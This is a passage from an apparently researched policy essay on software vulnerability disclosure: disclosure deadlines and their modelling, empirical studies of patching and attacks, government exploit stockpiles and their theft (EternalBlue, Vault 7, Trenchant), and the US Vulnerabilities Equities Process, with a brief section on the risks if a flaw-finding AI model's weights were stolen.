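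In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could use it to send people who typed their bank's address to a false site. Kaminsky and the main software makers, many of them competitors, kept the flaw secret for months while they wrote patches, which they released together in July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to publish the details for another month, to give administrators time to install the patches. But the flaw was much harder to keep secret once the patches were out. The details leaked in about two weeks, and a public exploit followed within days.

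Google formed Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw and then published it, with or without a patch. In December it published a flaw in Windows that Microsoft was about to fix, and Microsoft objected that its customers would suffer. In February 2015, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers with a patch scheduled. It also reported that makers had met the 90-day deadline for 85% of the first 154 flaws they fixed.

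A fixed deadline is good for integrity because outsiders can easily check whether the team keeps to it. It is weaker on authorisation because neither Microsoft nor its customers had agreed to it.

### What the best deadline depends on

CERT chose to wait 45 days before publishing a flaw, and Google chose 90. A simple model helps show when each is better. Before publication, losses come only from attackers who already know the flaw. After publication, many more attackers can cause losses until the maker has written a patch and users have installed it.

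Suppose secret attackers already know one flaw in ten, and each flaw they know costs users $10,000 a day. The average flaw then costs users $1,000 a day before publication. After publication, attacks on a flaw cost $64,000 a day until a patch exists. Makers release the patch on the deadline, or as soon afterwards as they can finish it. Some flaws are harder to repair than others, so half of the patches still unfinished on any day take at least another 15 days.

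Waiting one more day costs $1,000 in secret attacks. It saves $64,000 if the patch is still unfinished, and nothing otherwise. The researcher should therefore wait until the chance of an unfinished patch has fallen to one in 64. This takes six halvings of 15 days, or 90 days. In general,

best deadline = halving time × log₂(daily public losses ÷ daily secret losses).

| Situation | Halving time for unfinished patches | Secret losses per day | Best deadline |
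|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 days | $1,000 | 90 days |
| Makers write patches three times faster | 5 days | $1,000 | 30 days |
| Secret attackers know four flaws in ten | 15 days | $4,000 | 60 days |
| Both changes | 5 days | $4,000 | 20 days |

Faster repair and more secret attackers both make a shorter deadline better. A longer deadline is better when public attacks do more damage. If they do four times as much, the best deadline in the starting case rises to 120 days.

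In this model, the speed at which users install patches affects whether to publish at all, but not the deadline, because users take just as long to patch whenever publication happens. If they take 20 days on average, attacks during those days cost $1.28 million. Secret attacks at $1,000 a day would take about three and a half years to do as much damage. If users took two days, secret attacks would match the cost in about four months. Rescorla recommended automatic patching because it makes disclosure less costly.

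The model takes the maker's speed as given, but a deadline may make the maker work faster. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu analysed a public body that sets the deadline and a maker that decides when to release its patch. They concluded that makers typically release patches later than would be best for society, and that the public body should shorten the deadline to hurry them.

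Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publicity has this effect. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and compared published flaws with flaws that only the makers knew about. They estimated that publishing an unpatched flaw raised the chance of its maker releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not handled, so a confidential report from CERT may itself have led makers to respond faster.

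If publication speeds up repair by a factor of 2.5, publishing before the patch is ready does less damage, and the best deadline in the starting case falls from 90 days to about 70. The estimate supports Schneier's account of companies, but researchers did not choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws in a related data set went unpatched and questioned the belief that publicity hurries makers. Such raw times can mislead, because if researchers keep the most severe flaws private and makers repair severe flaws first, publicity will seem to have no effect even when it speeds up repair. Arora and colleagues could adjust for recorded differences such as severity, but not for everything a researcher knew when deciding whether to publish.

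### Attacks before and after publication

Publicity also helps attackers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* that software makers responded quickly to immediate disclosure, but that attacks became more frequent before declining over time. Comparing this increase with the attacks that happened in secret required finding those attacks first.

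In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for past zero-day attacks in records from the security company Symantec. Symantec had logged the programs that 11 million Windows computers downloaded from February 2008 onwards, whether or not anyone suspected the programs were malicious. Bilge and Dumitras took files that Symantec had since identified as exploits and searched the old logs for them. If a file appeared in the logs before the flaw it exploited became public, somebody had been using a zero-day.

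They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been zero-days. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average and 30 months at the longest. In these attacks, hackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After the flaws were published, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

The study's findings are good evidence that secret attackers existed and often went unnoticed for many months. Rescorla had cited an estimate that secret flaws leak after about a month, which looks much too short for the flaws in this sample. The study probably missed many secret attacks. It did not detect 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had already identified, mostly because the exploit files changed form from copy to copy.

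The size of the increase is less reliable. The counts before publication are downloads of files that Symantec later recognised, while the counts after it are detections by antivirus software, which finds far more once it has been updated to recognise an attack. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers knew before publication, so it can't show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that nobody else has found. Attack counts also give a stolen weapon design the same weight as an infected home computer. Because secret attackers choose valuable targets, the counts may understate the losses before publication.

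As a rough test of this uncertainty, the model above gives a best deadline of 15 days if public losses are twice secret losses, and about eight months if they are 100,000 times as large. The data do not show that Google's 90 days is better than CERT's 45. Secret attackers may also speed up when they expect publication. Bilge and Dumitras cite the 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which attackers sent the same exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public.

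### Releasing tools

Releasing a tool differs from publishing a single flaw, because a tool can let its user attack many systems without understanding how the attacks work. In 1993, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote that administrators should test their own sites by trying to break into them. In April 1995 they released SATAN, a free program that automated part of this testing. It scanned the computers on a network for known weaknesses and explained how to repair them.

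Newspapers and security officials feared that novices would use SATAN to break into computers everywhere, and Farmer lost a job at Silicon Graphics over its release. No one recorded a wave of break-ins on that scale, although few organisations reported break-ins at the time. SATAN also seems to have had limited benefit for defenders. When Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent internet sites in late 1996, roughly two-thirds had potentially serious weaknesses.

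H D Moore released Metasploit in 2003. Unlike SATAN, which only identified weaknesses, it could exploit them. Users could pick a working exploit from its library, point it at a target and choose what to do once inside. Critics expected it to let people with little skill carry out serious attacks, and criminals did adopt it. It also became a standard tool for the professionals whom companies hire to test their defences. Its net effect on break-ins is hard to separate from the general growth of internet crime in the same years.

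The best evidence on tools in general comes from Browne and colleagues' study of intrusions. As Rescorla summarises it, attackers broke into relatively few systems when they had only a description of a flaw, and into far more once a tool to exploit it was available. Publishing a description was thus less dangerous than critics of full disclosure feared, at least until somebody wrote the exploit, which took skill and time.

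SATAN and Metasploit contained only flaws that people had already found, so each patch made part of the tool useless against up-to-date machines. A tool that finds new flaws does not become obsolete in this way. The closest precedents from the period are fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of altered input until it crashes. Michał Zalewski publicly released AFL, a powerful fuzzer, in 2013, and defenders used it to find many flaws. But a fuzzer reports a crash, and its user still has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it.

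Rescorla explicitly excluded automatic discovery from the argument against finding flaws, and said that research into it might be worthwhile. The argument depends on *p* being small. If thousands of people run the same model on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so keeping quiet about one will protect users for less time. In the deadline model, automatic discovery would increase secret losses and speed up the writing of patches, both of which favour earlier publication. It would also make public attacks more damaging, which favours waiting. No measurement from before 2014 indicates which effect would be larger.

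Giving software makers a flaw-finding AI some months before everyone else would extend coordinated disclosure from individual flaws to the tool that finds them. Project Zero could set a 90-day deadline because each flaw needed one repair, and it was clear whether the maker had finished it in time. A head start with the AI has a natural end only if makers can fix most of the flaws it can find. Ozment's figures for OpenBSD give some hope that they can, but Rescorla's for Windows and Solaris give very little.

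## Secret government stockpiles and their theft, 2000 to 2025

While researchers and software makers argued about deadlines, intelligence agencies were collecting flaws that they did not intend to report. Retention means a government's decision to keep a flaw secret for its own use. Most of what the public knows about retention concerns the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones. This information is public largely because someone stole the NSA's tools.

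### Why agencies keep flaws

During the Second World War, the Allies could break Germany's Enigma cipher machine without weakening their own machines, because the two sides used different equipment. *Nobody But Us*, by Ben Buchanan, describes how that separation disappeared. Foreign armies, criminals and ordinary citizens now use the same operating systems, phones and network equipment. If the NSA leaves a flaw in Windows unfixed so that it can read a foreign ministry's files, American departments that run Windows remain vulnerable too.

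Agencies accept this risk partly because encryption scrambles messages so that only the recipient can read them. Someone who taps a cable may still learn who wrote to whom, but not what they wrote. When the US government served a secret legal demand on the company behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app, the company had little to hand over. But messages are still readable on the phones at each end, so an agency that can break into one of the phones doesn't need to break the encryption.

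A court can authorise the police to break into one suspect's phone, much as it authorises them to search one house. If the police had no such method, governments would press companies to build a way into every phone. The computer scientists Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau defended lawful hacking on these grounds in 2014. Software already contains flaws, so police who use one do not add a new weakness to everybody's phone. The four also thought that the police should report the flaws they find, a much stricter rule than intelligence agencies follow.

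Around 2000 the NSA began a secret programme to undermine encryption, and it became the sole editor of a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The standard contained a back door, a hidden weakness that let anyone who knew a certain secret decrypt messages. In 2008 somebody, probably the NSA, altered the code of the equipment maker Juniper so that the back door worked there. Juniper's customers included NATO and the US government. In 2012 an unknown party, quite likely a foreign intelligence service, took over the back door by replacing a few numbers in the code. An agency can avoid creating an opening like this one by using flaws already in the software instead of planting back doors, but it can also avoid it by reporting the flaws and using neither.

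Outsiders can't measure how much intelligence governments gain from the software flaws they keep secret. The best testimony concerns EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows that let an intruder with a foothold in a network spread quickly to its other computers. One former NSA employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another said using it "was like fishing with dynamite", according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. Both spoke anonymously about their own former work. Their accounts are believable because the NSA kept using the exploit for more than five years, even though some officials feared what would happen if it leaked.

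### Stuxnet

Agencies can also use flaws to damage a target. The best-known success is Stuxnet, a program that a small security company in Belarus discovered in June 2010 on a customer's computers in Iran. Journalists later reported that the United States and Israel had built it to slow Iran's nuclear programme, though neither government has officially admitted this. Stuxnet used at least five zero-days, a number Ben Buchanan calls unprecedented for a single operation.

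The uranium plant at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet was designed to spread on memory sticks. On each Windows computer it reached, it searched for Siemens software that controls industrial equipment, and then for the arrangement of machines at Natanz. If it found a match, it changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke. Meanwhile, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings.

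Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. Analysts' estimates of how long this delayed the programme range from a few months to about two years. An air strike might have done more damage, but it would probably have killed people and could have started a war. If states are going to attack each other's weapons programmes at all, this is a serious reason to let agencies keep some software flaws.

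Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, most of them in Iran. Stuxnet left nearly all of these undamaged because they did not match its target, but within weeks of its discovery criminals had copied the exploit it used to spread from memory sticks. Some of the flaws it exploited had already been exposed. A criminal program had used the memory-stick flaw in 2008, and a security magazine had described another, in Windows' printing service, in 2009, but apparently nobody at Microsoft had recognized the flaws from these earlier appearances.

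### Nobody but us

Leaving a flaw open can expose everyone, but the NSA feels free to do so if it believes that only it can exploit the flaw. It calls this judgement NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. He thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get such a flaw repaired.

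In Hayden's example, other governments could read a full description of the flaw and still be unable to use it. One such flaw may be that many encryption systems reuse the same large prime number. Ben Buchanan cites an estimate that a computer costing several hundred million dollars could crack about one such number a year. Cracking the first would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted connections that companies use for remote work. It isn't known whether the NSA has built such a machine, but few other organisations could afford to.

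Anyone who had a copy of EternalBlue, by contrast, could run it on an ordinary computer. For a flaw of this kind, the NOBUS judgement is a prediction that nobody else will get the exploit. An adversary could get it in four ways. It could find the same flaw independently, which the rediscovery studies in the next section examine. It could also buy the flaw from whoever sold it to the agency, steal the agency's copy, or capture the exploit when the agency uses it, since an attack delivers the exploit to the target's network.

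Adversaries can also copy an exploit when an agency uses it, and this seems to have happened to the NSA. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had been using NSA tools in March 2016, months before anyone published them. Symantec thought the group had probably copied them from an attack it observed. If so, good security at NSA headquarters would not have prevented the loss. The agency can reduce this risk by using an exploit rarely, but then it learns less from it.

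### The market that supplied agencies

Agencies find some flaws themselves and buy others. A leaked budget showed that the NSA planned to spend $25 million buying flaws in 2013. One supplier was Vupen, a French company that sold exploits by subscription to government agencies, including the NSA. In 2012 its researchers broke into Google's Chrome browser at a public contest and refused to tell Google how, because the method was worth more to their customers. Vupen's founder later started Zerodium, a broker that bought exploits from independent researchers and in 2015 offered $1 million for a way to break into an iPhone remotely.

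Other companies sold finished spying systems. Hacking Team, in Milan, supplied police and intelligence services in dozens of countries, including Sudan and Ethiopia. In July 2015, a year before the NSA's stockpile leaked, an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files. The files included exploits for unpatched flaws in Flash, a program that then ran video and games in most web browsers. Criminals were using one of these exploits within days.

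NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that takes over phones. In 2016 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to install it on the iPhone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, using three zero-days. Such uses fail the minimum standard for any legitimate holder, whatever the company's contracts say. NSO is also one of the few sellers that an outsider has successfully sued. WhatsApp sued it in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users, and in 2025 won damages and an order forbidding NSO to target WhatsApp again.

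A purchased flaw is hard to reconcile with NOBUS because the seller also knows it, may have told colleagues, and could sell it again. The security writer Tom Uren nevertheless defends buying from contractors in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (2025). The NSA wants exploits that it can use covertly for years, while the FBI may have to explain its methods in court, so the two are reluctant to share. Many smaller agencies also need exploits but could not staff a laboratory. These needs explain why a market exists, but with a market, more people in more organisations hold each flaw.

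At the Black Hat security conference in August 2014, Dan Geer proposed that the US government offer ten times any competing bid for a software flaw and then make every flaw it bought public. Geer was the chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves the CIA. Software makers would patch the flaws, which would make software safer everywhere and cause other countries' stockpiles to lose their value. The NSA had budgeted $25 million to buy flaws in 2013. Ten times that would have been $250 million, a small part of the agency's yearly budget of more than $10 billion, although other buyers were spending money on flaws too.

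Geer acknowledged that his plan depends on flaws being scarce. Rescorla and Ozment disagreed about whether they are. If a program contains 50 serious flaws, buying 40 of them makes it much safer, but if it contains 5,000, the government would mostly be paying people to look for more. Higher prices would also tempt programmers to plant flaws and sell them, and some sellers would stay loyal to other governments at any price. Even so, the plan, which the US government never adopted, would have protected people in other countries too, whereas a flaw kept secret helps one country at most.

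### The theft of EternalBlue

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of NSA exploits, mostly for corporate firewalls. It posted more material over the following months. The Obama administration decided that the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should warn the affected companies. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft patched the flaw used by EternalBlue, another NSA exploit. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

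How the Shadow Brokers got the tools is still not publicly known. The FBI had arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home a huge quantity of classified files over many years, including nearly the whole library of NSA hacking tools. He was sentenced to nine years in 2019 for keeping the files, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers. Whether or not he was their source, the NSA had failed to secure its tools, because one contractor was able to take them home.

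The NSA had been stricter about use. In EternalBlue's early years, when the exploit often crashed the computers it attacked, a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Such a rule protects people from a reckless operator, but not from a copy of the exploit kept in someone's house.

On 12 May 2017 attackers released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to copy itself from computer to computer, encrypted the files on each and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed that the program checked for a certain web address before spreading. He registered it that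 afternoon, and the spread slowed almost at once.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers had broken into the company that made a popular Ukrainian accounting program and sent its customers NotPetya disguised as an update. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It spread from Ukrainian offices through the networks of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and lost up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost several hundred million dollars. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

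The NSA bears more responsibility for WannaCry than for NotPetya. WannaCry could hardly have spread as it did without EternalBlue. NotPetya used EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit, but it also collected passwords from each infected computer and used them to log in to others. Its makers controlled the accounting program's updates and would have done great damage in Ukraine even without the NSA's tools.

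American computers mostly escaped WannaCry. Most of the people harmed, including British patients, Russian officials and Brazilian taxpayers, had never had a say in what the NSA kept. After the theft came to light, the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, told President Obama that he considered himself accountable for it. He stayed in the post until he retired in 2018. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and six Russian officers over NotPetya, but could not arrest any of them. The attackers deserve most of the blame, but a hospital in England had no way to hold the NSA accountable for its part.

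### The agencies' reply

Defenders of the NSA argue that it found and reported the flaw, and that the reporting worked because Microsoft released a patch 59 days before WannaCry spread. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* confirms that computers with the update were protected. WGBH's *Microsoft president urges nuclear-like limits on cyberweapons* (2017) reported that many companies had not installed it and that some victims were running Windows XP, a 16-year-old system. English hospitals had also received official warnings in March and April to install the patch.

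Slow patching was partly to blame for the damage WannaCry did. If every administrator had installed the patch within a month, the attack would have been a minor event. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cyber security official, told the Daily Herald that the real failure was that no senior official publicly announced how serious the flaw was. The NSA could have given that warning, but it would have had to admit where the danger came from.

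But the NSA reported the flaw only after losing it. If it had reported the flaw five years earlier, hospitals would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months, and many would have replaced their old computers by then. Attackers could have studied the earlier patch too, as Rescorla warned, but they would have had to write their own exploit. The Shadow Brokers gave them a finished one that even a novice could use. The timing was also somewhat lucky, because Microsoft would have had no patch ready if the Shadow Brokers had published everything in August 2016.

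Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied that reporting every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament", and called it nonsense to think that everything would then be fine. He is surely right that other states would go on collecting flaws. But "disarmament" is misleading, because reporting a flaw also takes it away from any rival who holds it, at least on computers whose owners install the patch, whereas giving up a missile leaves rivals' missiles as dangerous as before.

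Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Three months earlier, in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), Smith had proposed a treaty against attacks on civilians. His comparison understates the problem in one respect, because a military can discover that a missile is missing by counting its stock, whereas someone who copies an exploit leaves the original in place.

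### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, thousands of pages describing CIA tools for breaking into phones, computers and smart televisions. According to an internal CIA review, an employee had copied between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016, and the agency did not realise this until WikiLeaks published. US officials, however, told Reuters that they had known of a breach since late 2016. The review also concluded that the CIA might never have discovered the theft if a foreign state had taken the data and kept it secret.

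The review found that staff shared administrator passwords, nobody effectively controlled removable drives, and the system did not record what its users did. Many companies make these mistakes, but here they left some of the CIA's most sensitive tools exposed. The review also found that the unit had put building new weapons ahead of protecting the ones it had.

The leak mostly damaged the CIA itself. An audit found that it had compromised 91 of the more than 500 tools the agency was using in 2016. WikiLeaks held back most of the working code, and no attack on the scale of WannaCry followed, which is consistent with Browne and colleagues' study of intrusions. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the leak in 2022, and in 2024 a judge imposed a 40-year sentence that also covered crimes involving images of child abuse.

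### The executive who sold exploits to Russia

Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, finds software flaws and sells exploits to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Peter Williams, who had once worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA, became Trenchant's general manager. Between 2022 and 2025, he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). Their written contracts included extra payments for technical support. The broker, which the US Treasury identified as Operation Zero, advertises that it resells exploits to the Russian government.

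In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools, and Trenchant put Williams in charge of the investigation. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* that the company fired one of Williams's subordinates as a result of the investigation, while Williams kept stealing and selling tools, even during the weeks of meetings with FBI agents. Williams had passed background checks for years, but no one could check what Williams did as general manager.

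Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and in February 2026 received a prison sentence of 87 months. The judge later ordered Williams to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million. The defence argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified tools, and that Williams had chosen the ones least likely to do harm.

Someone was held accountable for this theft faster than for the earlier ones. But the charge was theft of trade secrets, so in law the victim was the company that made the exploits. The US sanctions on Operation Zero, announced on the day of the sentence, also relied on an act that protects American intellectual property, and were the first to do so, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). People whose phones the exploits could open had no part in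 the case, and nobody has published a list of the flaws.

Some of them may already have been attacked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that at least three parties used during 2025. A customer of a surveillance company used it against selected targets, then suspected Russian spies used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and finally criminals in China used it to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who opened their fake financial sites on an iPhone. According to Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), two former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit.

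The link to Williams is plausible but unproven. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Apple has patched the flaws, so only people with older software are still at risk, as with WannaCry.

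### If the stolen thing is a model

All of these thieves took a fixed list of exploits. The NSA could tell Microsoft which flaw to repair. If someone stole the weights of an AI model that finds flaws and writes exploits, the holder would have no such list to give anyone.

Suppose a thief steals 20 exploits, each of which would stay useful for a year. If the agency notices and warns the software makers, patches might cut this to three months each. Now suppose the thief instead steals a model that produces ten new exploits a month and stays ahead of defenders for two years. Warning the makers about 20 known flaws would barely help, because the model would produce 240 exploits, many of them for software that did not exist at the time of the theft.

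The holder's best response would be to run its own copy of the model on as much important software as possible and report every flaw it found to the makers. If they fixed four-fifths of the flaws the thief would have used, 48 exploits would remain, more than twice the original list. The holder would also have to know about the theft, and the CIA apparently took about a year to discover its loss.

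A large model's size offers limited protection against theft. The weights probably fill a few terabytes at most, and the upper estimate of what left the CIA is 34 terabytes. Running the model is a bigger obstacle, because it takes expensive specialised computers. A lone criminal who had the file might be unable to use it, which gives some support to Hayden's version of NOBUS. But a foreign intelligence service could certainly afford the computers, and a criminal group could afford to rent them. OpenAI's run against Linux cost only about $1,300 per working exploit.

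An insider like Williams might not steal the model's weights, since it would be easier to use legitimate access to the model and sell the vulnerabilities it finds. A model has an advantage over a folder of exploits in this case, because the holder can monitor how people use it. But the usage records are of little use if the suspect is in charge of reading them, so someone outside the project's management would also need to see them.

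It would also be harder to hold anyone responsible after a model was stolen. People could trace WannaCry's exploit to the NSA because the Shadow Brokers had published it with the agency's code names. An exploit written by a stolen model might contain nothing to identify the model, and investigators could easily mistake it for the work of a skilled person or a different model. A hospital attacked with it might never learn that an agency's or company's carelessness had contributed to the attack.

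An agency with an AI model that can break into most software would have less need of a stockpile. The NSA kept EternalBlue for five years partly because such a good exploit was hard to replace. If a model could find a substitute in a few days, the agency could look for a flaw when it had a target, use it, and report it once the operation ended. Thieves would have fewer exploits to steal, and the public would be exposed to each flaw for weeks instead of years. But keeping an old flaw would still be easier than finding a new one, so the agency would probably need a rule requiring it to report the flaws it used.

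## Rules for keeping or reporting flaws, 2008 to 2025

The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether an agency reports a flaw or keeps it, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" is Washington's word for the stakes that different departments have in a decision. A flaw in Windows may help the NSA gather intelligence but also endanger the banks that the Treasury oversees. The two are supposed to decide together what to do about it, but for the first few years they mostly didn't.

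### A secret policy that agencies ignored

The NSA had been reporting some flaws to companies since at least the 1990s. Richard George, who handled these reports until retiring in 2011, told Government Technology that anyone at the agency who found a flaw had to take it to an internal review board. If the NSA decided to report a flaw, it had to give the company enough detail to prove it was real. But because the board was internal, the decision stayed with an agency that also wanted to use the flaw.

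In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a secret directive on cyber security that called for a joint plan for offence and defence. Officials worked out a policy on flaws over the next two years and issued it in February 2010. It required agencies to submit newly discovered flaws to a board with members from across the government, but they failed to do so until 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, who became President Obama's cyber security adviser in 2012, said the NSA kept reviewing flaws itself but did not send them to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

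This breach of the policy was a clear failure of integrity, and no outsider could have noticed it because both the policy and the breach were secret. The NSA's long use of EternalBlue probably began in this period, when no other department could object.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked thousands of files on American surveillance, and Obama appointed five advisers to review that surveillance. In their report that December, they recommended that the government normally get zero-days fixed. Under their proposal, an agency could use one only rarely and briefly, to collect high-priority intelligence, and only after senior officials from several departments had approved.

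### Heartbleed and Daniel's questions

In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library used for as much as two-thirds of web traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years. The government denied this, and to make the denial more believable it revealed that it had a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, and that the process favoured disclosure.

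Later that month, *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014) listed nine questions to ask whenever an agency wanted to keep a flaw secret. Five concern the danger: how widely important systems use the software, how serious the risk is if nobody patches it, how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do, how likely somebody else is to find the flaw, and whether the government would notice if somebody did. Three concern the case for keeping it secret: how badly the agency needs the intelligence, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then report it. The last question is whether anyone can patch the flaw or reduce the danger at all.

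Goldsmith (2014), in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*, called Daniel's White House statement admirable for explaining what was at stake. The statement was looser than the advisers' recommendation that any use of a zero-day be rare and brief, because it made brevity only one of nine questions to consider. Daniel wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules" and gave the questions no weights, so two officials could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to keep or report the flaw.

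The underlying policy became public only because EFF, a digital rights group, sued for it. The government first argued that the whole document was secret, then released it with every reference to offensive use blacked out, including words it had already published elsewhere. It released a fuller version in January 2016.

### The charter of November 2017

After WannaCry, the White House published new rules in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The rules give priority to the public's interest in cyber security, and allow agencies to keep a flaw secret only if they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

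1. The agency that finds a flaw sends the process's secretariat a description of it, along with a recommendation to report or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day.
3. Members with a stake in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If they object, they have seven business days to reach agreement with the agency that found it.
4. If they can't agree, the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, tries to find a consensus and otherwise votes.
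5. A member that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to report, the agency that found the flaw tells the software's maker, preferably within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

The board also has options between keeping a flaw and reporting it. It can restrict how agencies use the flaw, warn only selected organisations, or tell the maker by "indirect means", a phrase the charter doesn't explain. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a flaw that the government has kept, the members have one business day to decide whether to report it.

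Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA, which is part of Defense, also runs the secretariat. The health department has no permanent seat. It could join a discussion about a flaw in hospital drug pumps by showing that it had a stake, but someone would first have to tell it about the flaw.

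The charter replaced Daniel's questions with four groups of criteria. The defensive group covers who uses the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what they could do with it, and whether users would install a patch. The operational group covers the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations. The other two cover the damage to the government's relations with industry and with other countries if its knowledge of the flaw came out. Harm to foreign patients therefore counts mainly as a possible diplomatic embarrassment, which gives those patients only a weak way to contest a decision.

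The charter exempts a flaw from the board's review if the agency that bought it promised the seller to keep it secret, or if a similar understanding with a foreign government covers it. The agency must still tell the board's chair about these flaws, and the members learn how many there are, but they don't vote on them. Zero Day explains that a seller needs a secrecy agreement when it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers. The board therefore doesn't review some of the flaws that other people are most likely to have.

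### What the published figures reveal

NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015) gave the best-known figure, that the agency had historically released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the rest, so the agency deliberately kept less than 9%.

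The 91% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Current and former officials said the NSA often used flaws in attacks before disclosing them, according to The Japan Times (2015). A flaw that the agency exploited for four years and then reported would still count towards the 91%. The figure also excludes flaws that never entered the review, as EFF pointed out. It counts a minor flaw the same as EternalBlue.

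Estimates of how many flaws the U.S. government keeps vary widely. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, thought it held dozens and added fewer than ten a year (Healey, in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016)), while many experts had guessed hundreds or thousands. CyberScoop reported that his estimate relied on the NSA's percentage, Daniel's statement, remarks by former officials, and a comparison of the $25 million budget for buying flaws with market prices. Most of this evidence came from the government itself, although the budget figure was leaked. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *NSA hack reveals flaws in White House zero-day process*, Healey thought that before 2014 the NSA had probably kept dozens of flaws a year, and a former NSA operator said the agency had "hundreds" and had reported none of them.

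The first official count of disclosed flaws appeared in early 2025, in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. Of those, 29 were new submissions and ten were from earlier years, when the board had decided to keep them. The yearly reviews therefore do sometimes reverse a decision, but the report doesn't include how long agencies had held those ten flaws or why the board changed its decisions.

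It also omits how many flaws the government kept. If the 29 were 91% of the new submissions, the board kept about three that year, in line with Healey's estimate, but if they were half, it kept 29. The published count gives no reason to prefer either figure.

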